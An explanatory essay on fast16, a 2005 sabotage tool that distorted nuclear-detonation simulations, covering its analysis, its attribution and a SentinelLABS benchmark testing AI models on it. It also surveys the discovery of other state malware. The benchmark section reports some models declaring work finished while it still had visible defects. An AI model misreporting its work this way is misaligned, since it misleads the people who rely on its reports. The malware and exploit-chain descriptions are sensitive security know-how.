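In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers released NSA files that included a list of Windows drivers that operators might find on a computer they had broken into. Some entries marked a driver as friendly, and others carried advice to pull back before two spying operations collided. The entry for a driver named fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Boldizsár Bencsáth of CrySyS Lab studied the list, but nobody outside government could say what fast16 was.

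The first explanation, *fast16* (2026), came nine years later from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne. It described a sabotage tool from 2005 that alters the results of engineering simulations. In May 2026, Symantec showed that these were simulations of nuclear detonations. AI models shortened part of this work, but most of the delay had other causes.

### A file that looked like nothing much

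If the compile dates are right, fast16's makers finished the driver on 19 July 2005 and the program that carries it on 30 August. The dates are plausible, because the driver can't run on Windows 7 or later and the programs it alters come from the same years.

No outside analyst is known to have had a copy of fast16 for its first twelve years or so. According to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, somebody uploaded one to VirusTotal in October 2017. SentinelLABS says only that this happened "nearly a decade ago", which sounds more like 2016. The date matters because an upload after the Shadow Brokers leak of April 2017 could have been a response to it. Zero Day suggests that the Shadow Brokers may even have uploaded the copy themselves. An earlier upload would suggest that it came from a victim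 or an investigator, and so that fast16 had been used against a real target. October 2017 is probably right, because it is the more precise date and loosely fits SentinelLABS's phrase.

VirusTotal's antivirus engines were no help. Even in 2026 only one of them flagged the carrier program, as generally malicious and with limited confidence.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, now at SentinelOne, noticed an unremarkable Windows program called svcmgmt.exe in 2019. He knew the name fast16 from the leak, but SentinelLABS says the search began with Lua, a small scripting language. Flame and several other advanced spying tools contain a Lua interpreter, which lets operators add functions without rebuilding the whole implant, and the researchers wanted to know who had done this first. Compiled Lua code starts with a recognisable four-byte mark, so they searched old malware collections for it and found svcmgmt.exe.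 The program contained a debug path ending in fast16.pdb, which connected it to the leaked list.

Another seven years passed before anyone published an explanation. Zero Day reports that Guerrero-Saade tried for years to decipher the code and failed. One reason for the delay is that the driver closely resembles a rootkit, a program that hides other malware from the user and from security products. Most people who looked at the driver thought it was a rootkit, and they had little interest in one that was twelve years old.

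### How fast16 gets into a calculation

The carrier, svcmgmt.exe, runs as a Windows service. It stores the fast16.sys driver, a small library that reports new network connections, and encrypted Lua code that directs the operation. Before installing anything, it checks the Windows registry for 18 security products and stops if it finds one. SentinelLABS thinks the list shows which products the operators expected on their target's network.

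The carrier then copies itself to other computers through shared folders. SentinelLABS thought this depended on weak or default administrator passwords. Symantec's *Fast16* reports instead that the malware uses the credentials of whoever is logged in. Symantec also found that it only copies itself to machines with internal or neighbouring addresses, so it should not have escaped to the wider world as Stuxnet did. Spreading also protected the sabotage, because an engineer who doubts a result will probably rerun the simulation on another computer, which will give the same wrong answer if it is infected too.

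The driver loads with the disk drivers when Windows starts and sits above the file system, where it can change a program's code as Windows reads it from disk into memory. It switches off the Prefetcher, a Windows feature that speeds up loading, so that no code bypasses the driver. It does nothing until the Windows desktop has opened, and then considers only .EXE files with the word "Intel" at a particular place in the header. Intel's compilers left that mark, so the developers must have known which compiler had produced their target.

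Next the driver compares the code with 101 rules, each containing a short pattern of bytes. Some patterns have gaps so that one rule can match several compiled variants of the same instructions. Some rules set a flag that a later rule checks, which lets the driver make a change in stages. Most rules either record the address of something the attackers will need or divert the program into code the attackers added. Most of the added code is ordinary diversion code, but one large block contains only floating-point arithmetic, which scales the numbers in three arrays. This convinced SentinelLABS that the driver was not a rootkit, because a rootkit doesn't need such arithmetic to hide files.

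### From three candidates to a nuclear weapon

SentinelLABS did not have the target program, so it turned the 101 rules into search patterns and ran them over a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and three engineering packages accounted for nearly all the matches of interest. LS-DYNA, which began at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the 1970s, models crashes and explosions. PKPM is a Chinese program for structural engineering, and MOHID models the movement of water. SentinelLABS favoured LS-DYNA because public reports had linked it to Iranian weapons research. It also asked others to help.

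Ruben Santamarta, an independent security researcher, replied within days. *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, published on his website Reversemode, analyzes the function that does the arithmetic, which is 1,104 bytes long and has 170 bytes of settings. One part of the function monitors a quantity in the simulation until it reaches five times its starting value. Another part tracks a second quantity and its highest value so far. Once both are ready, the function sets two thresholds. Below the lower threshold it leaves the result unchanged, between the two it reduces the result linearly, and above the upper one it uses a constant from the settings.

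Santamarta could read the settings, which included 60.0, 48.0 and a reference value of 19.0, but not their units. He published graphs of the resulting curves in case someone recognized them. He guessed that the attackers wanted to distort how a material responds to stress, but he was not sure anyone would ever find out what was being simulated.

Symantec found out a few weeks later, with help from the Institute for Science and International Security, the think tank that had matched Stuxnet's motor speeds to Iran's centrifuges. It first established that the rules fit certain versions of LS-DYNA and of AUTODYN, a similar program that SentinelLABS had not proposed. It then looked at when the added code acts. Users of both programs choose from a numbered list of equations of state, which are formulas for how a material's pressure changes as it is compressed. In LS-DYNA, fast16 acts only if the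 user has chosen number 2, 3 or 7, all of which are for high explosives. In AUTODYN, the numbers are 3, 5 and 11, two of which are for explosives and the other for an ideal gas.

The last condition is that the simulated material's density passes 30 grams per cubic centimetre, at which point the code starts to reduce its chosen values. Uranium's normal density is about 19, the number in Santamarta's settings, so the threshold is about 1.6 times that. Gold and tungsten have almost the same density, so 19.0 alone would not have identified uranium. But Symantec argues that uranium reaches 30 only in the shock of an implosion, and the choice of explosives models fits that. In an implosion bomb, explosives around a uranium core compress it until neutrons from each splitting nucleus are likely enough to split others that a chain reaction takes off.

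As with Stuxnet, the programmers got stuck when they needed a specialist in the target. This time the answer came about a month after the first public analysis, whereas Stuxnet was matched to Iran's centrifuges about six months after its discovery. Publication clearly helped, because it gave Symantec and Santamarta access to SentinelLABS's rules and file fingerprints. SentinelLABS had held the sample for much longer without getting this far.

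By July, SentinelLABS no longer considered PKPM and MOHID suitable candidates. The rules match them only in scattered places, often in code that the compiler adds to many programs, and the resulting changes make no sense together.

### What the engineers saw

Symantec describes three ways in which fast16 tampers with results. The crudest, which it calls mechanism A, lets the calculation through unchanged the first and sixteenth time. At other times, if an input value lies between 30 and 65, it cuts the output to a tenth and keeps it there. Mechanism B, for LS-DYNA, and mechanism C, for AUTODYN, reduce the stress or pressure gradually as the density rises. If ρ is the density, E the density at which the reduction would reach its maximum, and m the fraction of the true value left at that point, the code multiplies the true value by

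1 − (1 − m) × (ρ − 30) / (E − 30)

The table gives Symantec's settings. The last column shows the formula's result at 33 grams per cubic centimetre, the highest density in Symantec's own test of LS-DYNA.

| Mechanism | E, in g/cm³ | Left of the true value at E | Left of the true value at 33 g/cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (LS-DYNA) | 60 | 1% | 90% |
| C (AUTODYN) | 60 | 42% | 94% |
| C (AUTODYN) | 40 | 10% | 73% |
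| C (AUTODYN) | 47 | 10% | 84% |
| C (AUTODYN) | 48 | 8% | 85% |

Zero Day gives the simplest account of the effect, based on interviews with Symantec's researchers and with David Albright, the institute's president. As the simulated core neared a chain reaction, the engineers saw pressures lower than the true ones and concluded that their design had failed. They might then have added explosive or changed their calculations, and got another bad result. Albright thinks this would have wasted time and damaged morale. He doubts that the wrong figures would have made it into real hardware, a possibility SentinelLABS had raised when it wrote of catastrophic damage.

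Symantec's own report is more cautious, leaving open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just inconsistent numbers. This kind of simulation advances in tiny steps, and the pressure at one step affects how the material moves in the next. Pressure inside the uranium resists compression. If fast16 lowers that pressure, the simulated metal becomes too soft, and in Symantec's test it ended up more compressed than it should have been. An engineer looking at pressure would see a failing design, while one looking at density might see a better design than the real one.

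It is also unclear whether the tampering was subtle. Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found the graphs odd if the values were only 1 to 5 per cent too low. With the settings in the table, the reduction passes 5 per cent at a density of between 30.6 and 32.6 grams per cubic centimetre, depending on the version. Mechanism A's sudden drop to a tenth is even harder to overlook. Symantec says that the results might have looked reasonable to a layman but wrong to an expert, and the people running these simulations were presumably experts.

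The order of fast16's 101 rules is the one hint that the software's users noticed something. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. If the developers added the groups in the order in which they appear, they added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users had gone back to the older version because the newer one was giving strange results, and that the attackers followed them. To do that, the attackers would have needed somebody to keep reporting which software the engineers used. The order of a list is weak evidence for this explanation, since another team might have been using the older version all along.

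### Was it Iran, and did it come before Stuxnet?

None of the published analyses names a victim, so the case for Iran has to rest on evidence from outside the file. Zero Day's article reports that nuclear experts are certain about the target, but it also quotes Albright saying that he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

He prefers Iran because of the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. Academic papers show that Iranians were using LS-DYNA and AUTODYN in those years. In 2018 Israel obtained an archive of Iranian documents from the Amad Project, the earlier weapons programme, and Israel's prime minister showed a video from the archive of a simulated implosion. This evidence fits Iran well. North Korea fits less well, partly because its early bomb programme relied on plutonium.

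One difficulty with the case for Iran is that US intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the date of the sample. Israeli and German intelligence believed that the work had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale without physical tests, which would have made computer simulations more important and a more attractive target. The attackers also had to act on what they believed at the time, and between 2003 and 2005 agencies thought the programme was active. The later American judgement therefore weakens the case for Iran only slightly, though it leaves some doubt about how much simulation there was to sabotage.

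The evidence on who built fast16 is also circumstantial. The leaked list's instruction to NSA operators to carry on implies that the NSA knew the driver and wasn't worried about it, which suggests that the United States or a friendly country built it. The instruction also suggests that operators might find the driver on a target's computer, and it is the best public evidence that anyone ever used the driver. SentinelLABS adds that the files contain version marks in a style from 1970s and 1980s Unix systems, and infers that the developers were experienced engineers from government or military work. Many civilian programmers learned the same habits, so this clue is much weaker than the leaked list.

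SentinelLABS says that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, counting to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Symantec counts to Stuxnet's first use in 2007 and puts the gap at about two years. Zero Day compares when the two tools were developed, and says that fast16 did not really come before Stuxnet at all. Stuxnet's command servers were registered in November 2005, less than three months after the fast16 carrier was compiled, and Stuxnet's makers tested the sabotage in the United States in early 2006. On that evidence the two projects overlapped, and may well have belonged to one campaign. Still, the finished fast16 files are older than any known copy of Stuxnet. SentinelLABS also calls fast16 the first operation of its kind. Nobody can know that, but it is the earliest anyone has found, and it went unexplained for twenty years.

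### What AI did in the original investigation

Zero Day gives AI a large part in the breakthrough. It says Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher working with SentinelOne, turned to AI after years of failure and were surprised by what it showed them. *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, Red Sky Alliance's repost of a July 2026 SentinelLABS article, gives AI a more modest role.

In his Black Hat Asia talk on fast16, Kamluk described how five AI models had tried to analyse the sample without help: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 4.2 Reasoning. The best answer any of them gave was that fast16 was a rootkit, the same mistake most human analysts had made at first sight.

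The models were much more useful as assistants. Kamluk's analysis originally took three weeks of dedicated work. SentinelLABS says that with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a less experienced reverse engineer could do it in 8 to 10 hours. If Kamluk worked 40 hours a week, that is 12 to 15 times faster. But he started without knowing what fast16 was, and SentinelLABS arrived at the shorter figure when it already knew the answer. Someone who already suspects that the driver alters calculations can steer a model away from the rootkit theory in the first hour. The time saved may still be large, but measuring it fairly would require a sample that nobody had solved.

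Three weeks is also short compared with the seven years that passed after Guerrero-Saade found the file. A skilled person could do the work without AI once somebody decided that an old, apparently dull driver was worth three weeks. Faster analysis could help by making it reasonable to check many dull files in the hope of finding another fast16. Symantec credits the Institute for Science and International Security with discovering that the target was a nuclear weapon, without mentioning AI.

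### fast16 as a test for newer models

SentinelLABS then turned its investigation into a test for AI models. Each model received the sample, the disassembler IDA Pro, a sealed workspace with no internet access, and written instructions on how to work through a program. It first had to annotate the code by renaming variables, correcting data types, sorting functions by purpose and extracting the hidden parts. It could explain what the malware did only after the researchers had approved the annotations, and it had to tie each claim to an exact address in the code. This order was meant to stop a model from producing a plausible report without doing the analysis.

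The test has eight levels, and each introduces new material:

| Level | New material | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The carrier program | Annotate all the components, find the patching engine and write a report |
| 2 | One LS-DYNA installer | Decide whether fast16 would affect it, and how |
| 3 | More versions of LS-DYNA | Work out which versions are real targets, since most are not |
| 4 | PKPM and MOHID | Recognise that they are unsuitable |
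| 5 | Some AUTODYN components | Test Symantec's claim about a version that SentinelLABS did not have |
| 6 | Published analyses by SentinelLABS, Symantec, Santamarta and others | Check each claim against the evidence in the code |
| 7 | Examples of good threat reports | Write a report fit for publication |
| 8 | Further AUTODYN components | Revise earlier conclusions where necessary |

The researchers judged whether a model made sensible technical decisions and how far into the investigation it kept doing so, but they did not give a numerical score. Most models made sensible decisions but did badly at sustaining them as the investigation went on.

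GPT-5.5 sometimes ran for a day or two without a break and annotated carefully, but it never finished level 1. Neither did the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which had a single run on a budget of $100 and had to restore 113 functions from a backup after losing them from its files. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further, but tended to report work as finished while it still had visible defects. Only GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight levels, in each of three runs at different settings.

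The most instructive part of GPT-5.6 Sol's record is a mistake it corrected. In one run, it found that fast16's rules also matched code in MOHID and PKPM, and proposed that the driver was a general compatibility tool rather than a weapon. The matches were real, and SentinelLABS had made a similar observation early in its own work. The model then checked whether the matches in each program formed a working set of changes, and found that they did in LS-DYNA but not in MOHID or PKPM. It withdrew the theory, kept the measurements and marked the theory as abandoned so that later steps would not rely on it. SentinelLABS says the model's argument for the correction was better than the one its own researchers had found.

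That is a big improvement on the models that stopped at "rootkit" a few months earlier, but it is hard to say how big. The earlier models had to triage the file on their own, while the later ones received a detailed method and human review at important moments. GPT-5.6 Sol's training data may also have included the published analyses. SentinelLABS says that each model had only a few runs, that the operators' involvement affected the work throughout, and that even the best runs contained serious errors.

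Accounts also differ on which models finished. *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models*, a SecurityWeek report that Brownie2019 reposted on the MalwareTips forum, says only GPT-5.6 Sol did. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), an announcement for a September webinar, says two of six model families did, but does not name the second. The company may have tested more models over the summer. The announcement also mentions a run in which an automatic check reported "no failures" for a wrong conclusion.

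SentinelOne also has a commercial interest in the result. According to SecurityBrief, the company offers customers a service that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, and one of its executives praised that model's malware analysis. This doesn't make the test wrong, and SentinelLABS has released its refined annotations so that others can check them against the sample. But the same company chose the case, wrote the reference answer, supervised the runs and judged them.

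### Other measurements of AI in reverse engineering

A study with more people and more programs, reported in 2026 at the computer security conference NDSS, had less dramatic results. It tested 24 experts and 24 novices at reverse engineering with AI help, and the novices gained a great deal while the experts gained little. This agrees with half of SentinelLABS's claim, that AI made fast16 manageable for a less experienced analyst, but gives less reason to think that Kamluk himself would have worked a dozen times faster.

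Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026), which summarises a paper on AI and malware analysis, mentions a less encouraging study. Security professionals with generative AI did no better than beginners without it, and had trouble spotting the tool's mistakes. The tasks and tools differ too much to average such results, but they all suggest that an expert's involvement doesn't guarantee that AI will help. They also support SentinelLABS's insistence on checking every claim against an address.

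For models working alone, the closest comparison is BinaryAudit, a benchmark by the software company Quesma and Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse engineer known for finding malicious code in Polish trains. They hid backdoors (secret ways in) in compiled programs of around 40 megabytes and gave models tools such as Ghidra to find them. In the first results, reported in HackerNoon's *Claude Can Code. Can It Detect Backdoors in Binaries?*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found relatively obvious backdoors 49 per cent of the time, and most models also raised false alarms about clean programs. By August 2026, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* ranked 26 models on 33 tasks. Opus 4.6 was second, again with 49 per cent.

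Opus 4.6 also failed on fast16 when it worked alone, but that task differs from BinaryAudit, in which a model must find a small malicious part of a large, otherwise harmless program. The whole fast16 file is malicious, and the difficulty is understanding its purpose. False alarms, a serious problem in BinaryAudit, hardly matter here.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) presents a newer benchmark, SRE-Bench. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing its 19 programs from scratch and kept them private so that no model could have seen the source code in training. They used 44 techniques for obstructing analysis to turn the programs, which average 16,900 lines, into 262 compiled files, and set 1,572 questions with definite answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that finished the fast16 test, did best of the five models tested. It averaged 61.4 per cent per file but solved only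 31.5 per cent of the files completely. These figures are a better guide to its general ability than three runs on one famous sample, though on the benchmark it did not have the human supervision that helped it with fast16.

fast16 was also fairly easy to open up by the standards of state malware. The carrier is about 315 kilobytes and the driver 45, and analysts could decrypt the hidden parts with what they found in the file. They could not do that with GrayFish, and without the victim's machine a better model would be as stuck as Kaspersky's analysts were.

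## What does the public record miss?

fast16 went unexplained for over twenty years, longer than any other state tool in the public record. In other famous cases the discovery lag was shorter but usually still several years.

### How long discovery takes

Most of the dates in the table come from analyses described earlier. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) gives 2007 as the likely year Flame was created. Malpedia, an online malware catalogue, lists the attackers behind Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones, as active since at least 2019. Paganini's *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature* (2023) dates Kaspersky's discovery of the campaign to early June 2023. Symantec published the first account of Regin, the spying platform that led Kaspersky to the Equation Group.

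| Tool or group | Earliest known date | First public analysis | Lag | Source of the earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet 1.x | June 2009 | June 2010 | 1 year | Symantec |
| Flame | 2007, or 2010 at the latest | May 2012 | 2 to 5 years | The Intercept; Fillinger |
| Operation Triangulation | 2019 | June 2023 | about 4 years | Malpedia |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | November 2007 | February 2013 | 5 years 3 months | McDonald and colleagues |
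| Regin | 2008 | November 2014 | about 6 years | Symantec |
| Equation Group | August 2001 | February 2015 | 13 years 6 months | Kaspersky |
| fast16 | August 2005 | April 2026 | 20 years 8 months | SentinelLABS |

The median lag is about five years. Several lags would be longer if counted from an earlier starting point. Stuxnet 0.5's lag would be over seven years if counted from the registration of its command servers, and Kaspersky thought parts of Regin dated from 2003.

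A lag can include years in which outsiders already had the file. Stuxnet 0.5 was in a public scanning service for its entire lag of five years and three months. fast16's lag includes 11 or 12 years before it was uploaded to VirusTotal and about nine years after. The figures are approximate because accounts date the upload to either 2016 or October 2017. The attackers' care affects how soon a copy turns up. After that, the delay depends on whether anybody notices the file, understands it and is willing to publish.

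The table understates the problem because it leaves out tools that nobody has found, including some that will be found later. A tool that a state built in 2019 and an analyst explains in 2039 would have a lag of 20 years, but in 2026 the longest lag the table can show for a 2019 tool is seven years. Operation Triangulation's four-year lag is therefore poor evidence that discovery has become faster since fast16.

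There is some bias in the other direction, because a long-hidden tool makes a better story than one an antivirus product caught in a week. The seven cases are famous, not a random sample of what analysts have found. But a bigger collection would still cover only the attacks that somebody wrote up. 360 Threat Intelligence Center (2019), part of a Chinese security company, counted 478 public reports on advanced attackers in 2018 and at least 80 named groups to date. Koo (2025), which looks for long-term trends in such reports, notes that the attacks often go undetected for long periods.

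### The NSA's list of other attackers

The best partial count of what outsiders had missed comes from the NSA. When its operators break into a computer, they check whether foreign spies are already on it, because those spies could steal the NSA's tools or attract attention to the machine. The Shadow Brokers' files included the scripts for this check, which an NSA team called Territorial Dispute had written. Intelligence sources told The Intercept that the agency set up the team after hackers, probably Chinese, stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter in 2007.

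The scripts contain 45 signatures, labeled Sig1 to Sig45 rather than with the names that security firms use. The NSA was therefore tracking at least 45 operations by 2013, the likely year of the theft. Boldizsár Bencsáth and colleagues from CrySyS Lab and the Hungarian firm Ukatemi spent a year trying to match the signatures to known malware. By March 2018, when they presented their results, they had definitively identified only a handful of the groups and had plausible guesses about many others. Most of the 45 still had no firm match, though it is less clear how many had no match at all.

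The team numbered its signatures in the order it added them, so the numbers help to date what the NSA knew. Bencsáth's group identified Sig1 as Agent.btz, a worm that got into the US military's classified network, and Sig8 as Stuxnet. A former official said the team added the Stuxnet signatures in 2010, when the worm was spreading out of control and "there were cleanup efforts". Sig25 refers to Dark Hotel, a spying group that may be South Korean. Kaspersky exposed Dark Hotel in 2014, but the NSA possibly knew of some of its tools as early as 2011. This is one uncertain case, but direct comparisons between secret and public discovery are very rare.

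An unmatched signature may belong to a group that security firms already know. SecurityWeek reports that each signature has only one to five indicators, such as a file name, while security firms typically collect tens or hundreds for a group. A firm could therefore know a group well without having seen the particular file on the NSA's list. Separate signatures also don't always mean separate groups. Stuxnet has its own signature, and Flame probably does too, but their makers overlapped.

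Still, researchers have used the list to find groups they had not known about. Packet Storm's *Kaspersky identifies mysterious APT mentioned in 2017 Shadow Brokers leak* reports one case. Sophos' *Shadow Broker leaked NSA files point to unknown APT group* describes another, in which a researcher claimed to have found a previously unknown group from the same files.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. The estimate is

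total ≈ (first catch × second catch) / number caught twice

In principle, this method could work for hacking groups too. If security firms had known of 60 groups in 2013, and 30 of them were among the NSA's 45, the formula would give 90 in total. The 60 and the 30 are only examples, but even with better figures the estimate would be unreliable, mainly because the method assumes that a group on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Careless groups are likely to be on both lists and careful ones on neither, which would make the estimate too low. Failing to recognize that a group is on both lists would push it too high. The NSA's list therefore proves that there was more to find in 2013, but not how much.

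### The part of Gauss that nobody could read

Analysts sometimes have a complete malware file but can't read the part they most want to understand. In August 2012 Kaspersky described Gauss, a spying tool related to Flame that it had found mostly in Lebanon. Its analysts could read most of the code, including the parts that stole login details for Lebanese banks, but not a payload in the module that handled USB sticks, because the attackers had encrypted it and left out the key.

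Gauss tries to build the key from information on each machine it reaches:

1. It lists the folders where Windows looks for programs, along with any names in the Program Files folder that start with an unusual character, such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter.
2. It joins these entries in pairs, adds a fixed value to each pair and runs the MD5 hash function 10,000 times.
3. It compares each result with a stored value. If one matches, Gauss repeats the calculation with a different fixed value to produce the key. If none does, the payload stays encrypted.

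The right machine must therefore have a particular combination of folder names. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations, then published the data needed to test a guess and asked cryptographers for help. More than a decade later, nobody had published a solution.

The main obstacle is probably guessing the right names, not computing power. With a million candidates for each half of the pair, an analyst would have 10^12 pairs to test, which would take about 10^16 runs of MD5. A recent high-end graphics card can do roughly 10^11 runs a second, so it would finish in a little over a day. But the search would fail if either correct name were missing from the candidates, and one may belong to a program that exists at only one site.

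A list of discovered tools would include Gauss, but the public still doesn't know what its payload did because the payload is encrypted. Analysts could work out part of what Stuxnet and fast16 did and then ask a specialist about the rest. With Gauss, a wrong guess at the decryption key doesn't reveal how close it was. The attackers chose which part to encrypt this way, presumably the part they most wanted to protect.

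### Operation Triangulation and the modern phone

Most of the malware in the earlier cases ran on Windows versions that are long out of date. Operation Triangulation is a better test of how much outsiders can recover from a modern phone, which gives its owner much less access to the system than a PC does.

Kaspersky found the attack because the attackers had targeted its staff. While monitoring its own Wi-Fi, the company noticed suspicious traffic from several iPhones. The attackers had deleted the malicious messages, so the analysts worked from indirect traces. The phones' records showed that a suspicious process called BackupAgent had run seconds after a change to a message-attachment folder. The folder was now empty, which suggested that an attachment had arrived and been removed. The analysts wrote a tool to look for such traces in phone backups and tried to intercept a fresh copy of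 the message. Schneier (2024), in *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days*, quotes an estimate that the attack reached "dozens if not thousands" of iPhones over four years.

Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), three of the Kaspersky analysts, called it the most sophisticated attack chain they had ever seen. The victim did not have to click on anything. In outline, it worked like this:

1. The attackers sent an iMessage with a malicious PDF, which the phone processed without showing anything. The PDF exploited a flaw in a font instruction that dated from the early 1990s.
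2. A JavaScript program of about 11,000 lines used a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, to read and write all the phone's physical memory.
3. Recent iPhones have extra hardware protection for the most sensitive memory. The program bypassed it through an undocumented feature of Apple's chips.
4. The attackers now had full control, but did not install the spyware yet. They erased their traces and opened an invisible Safari window on a web page that checked whether they had the right victim.
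5. If they did, the page attacked the phone again through a flaw in Safari and a second, differently written kernel exploit. This second attack loaded the spyware.

The chain used four zero-days: the flaws in the font instruction, the kernel and Safari, and the hardware feature. The feature was the hardest to explain. To use it, the attackers wrote data, a destination address and a check value to hardware registers, which are fixed addresses that control parts of a chip. Larin searched Apple's firmware, published source code and lists of hardware addresses, but found no mention of these registers.

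He worked out from three clues that the registers belonged to the graphics coprocessor. Their addresses were close to ones the coprocessor was known to use, the exploit began by changing a graphics power setting, and the coprocessor crashed when he tried to access the registers himself. He also tested a Mac with an M1 chip, which has the same feature, and saw no sign of macOS using it.

Larin thought the check value was a weak secret hash, because the exploit calculated it from an unfamiliar table of numbers. He searched a large collection of programs for the table and found nothing. In January 2024, less than two weeks after the analysts published their findings, the hardware hacker Hector Martin recognised the check value as an error-correcting code, which detects and repairs damaged bits. The Kaspersky team then concluded that the feature gave direct access to the cache, a small, fast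 memory near the processor.

Martin's discovery makes it more plausible that the attackers found the feature by experiment. Each bit of data corresponds to one ten-bit number in a table of 256, so somebody who could test one bit at a time would need at most 256 × 1,024, or about 262,000, attempts to rebuild the table. But they would first have to know that the feature existed, what each register did and in what order to use them. Larin and colleagues could not tell from the exploit whether the attackers had worked this out themselves or somebody had revealed it by mistake. Readers of their article suggested a deliberate backdoor or stolen Apple test software.

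Outsiders therefore worked out nearly everything the attack did, but not how the attackers learned enough to build it. They were also lucky that the attackers chose these victims, because few other targets employ malware analysts who watch the office Wi-Fi and can spend more than six months on an investigation.

### How Coruna came to light

By the end of 2023, Larin and colleagues had almost finished analyzing the Triangulation chain. They had noticed that its second kernel exploit contained many tools that the attackers hardly used. The reason may be that the exploit belonged to a larger collection, part of which came to light in 2026.

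Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit kit with 23 exploits that form five complete attack chains. They cover the versions of Apple's system from September 2019 to December 2023. Google needed most of a year and three different users to collect them:

| When | Who used the kit | What Google obtained |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of an unnamed surveillance company | Parts of one attack chain |
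| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian spying group, on hacked Ukrainian websites | Three of the exploits for the browser stage, before the server went down |
| End of 2025 | Financially motivated hackers operating from China, on fake finance websites | The whole kit |

The kit's first two users had chosen their victims carefully, but the third attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited its sites. At least once, the third user also put the debug version online, which included the names the developers had given the exploits and the kit itself. If the kit had stayed with its first known user, outsiders might still have only parts of one exploit chain.

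Google published its analysis in March 2026, 13 months after it first captured part of the exploit kit. Eleven of the 23 exploits it listed have no CVE number, the identifier for publicly catalogued flaws. Google warned that it might revise the list, but nobody could have used the flaws already on record to work out how much the kit could do.

Two of Coruna's exploits used the same flaws as Operation Triangulation. This alone did not prove a common maker, because the details had been public for years and other researchers had written their own exploits. Kaspersky's *Coruna* found better evidence by comparing the code of components that the company's analysts had collected from still-working download links in Google's report. One of the five kernel exploits was an updated version of the Triangulation exploit they had found in 2023. It checked for the test release in which Apple had fixed the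 flaw after Kaspersky's report. Kaspersky (2026) was confident that the same author had written the kernel exploits for both.

The other four kernel exploits use the same underlying code. Two of them came after Operation Triangulation was discovered, so publication did not stop the developers. The other two may have existed in 2023 without Kaspersky seeing them. Kaspersky thinks Coruna is a newer version of a framework that Operation Triangulation used at least in part. If so, Kaspersky's detailed 2023 study covered only part of what the developers had.

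The findings also make it harder to tell what counts as a state tool. Neither firm says who built the framework, and three very different users have had copies of Coruna. Google suspects there is an active market in second-hand exploits. Two weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on DarkSword, another iPhone attack chain that several groups had adopted. Tools are easier to catch once they spread, so the public record probably underrepresents those that stay with one careful owner.

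### Reasons to keep quiet

Some tools are missing from the public record because the people who found them chose not to publish. Regin is the clearest example. When Symantec described Regin in November 2014, F-Secure revealed it had first seen the malware on a customer's server in early 2009, and Kaspersky had known about it since 2012. Part of the delay was innocent, because Regin comes in encrypted stages and each firm had only some of them. But Ronald Prins of the Dutch firm Fox-IT, which had helped clean up an infection at the Belgian telephone company Belgacom, told Mashable he hadn't wanted to interfere with American and British operations. F-Secure's Mikko Hyppönen said customers had asked his company to keep quiet.

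In 2021, Google described a campaign that had used 11 zero-days against phones and Windows computers. *MIT Technology Review* then reported that the attackers worked for a Western government and that Google had ended a live counterterrorism operation. Google had published the flaws but not the attackers' identity or targets. The decision caused disagreement inside the company, according to the magazine. So even a firm willing to expose an ally's tools may leave out what readers need to judge the operation.

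Governments can also make it harder for a firm to find attacks. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, and the company closed its American business. The government's reason was the risk of Russian interference, not Kaspersky's research, but the ban still reduced the telemetry Kaspersky gets from American machines. This probably limits its ability to find attacks on Americans more than attacks by American spies, who mostly work abroad. Kaspersky has continued to publish research on tools that may come from the West, including Coruna.

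A report can also raise suspicion about its publisher's motives. Two days after SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, explained fast16, the Chinese firm Antiy replied with *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (25 April 2026). Antiy praised the analysis as highly professional, but argued that SentinelOne had timed it to intimidate Iran during a crisis in the Middle East. It pointed to the company's government contracts, its well-connected staff and its report's hints that the United States was responsible.

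Those ties are a fair reason to examine what SentinelOne chooses to publish, but they are weak evidence for Antiy's accusation. SentinelOne's analysts had worked on fast16 for years and presented it at a regular industry conference. Antiy produced no evidence that a government had influenced the date. Its argument would also be very hard to disprove, because an American firm could be accused of protecting its government if it hid an American tool and of advertising the government's power if it exposed one. Antiy itself states openly that it keeps to its "own political stance" when it judges why others publish.

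### Can rivals fill the gaps?

A cover-up would need the cooperation of security firms that compete for customers and attention, including firms in rival countries. A Russian or Chinese firm has good reason to expose a tool that an American firm prefers not to discuss. Kaspersky's reports on Flame and the Equation Group support this. American companies have also exposed tools from their own side, including Stuxnet while it was still active.

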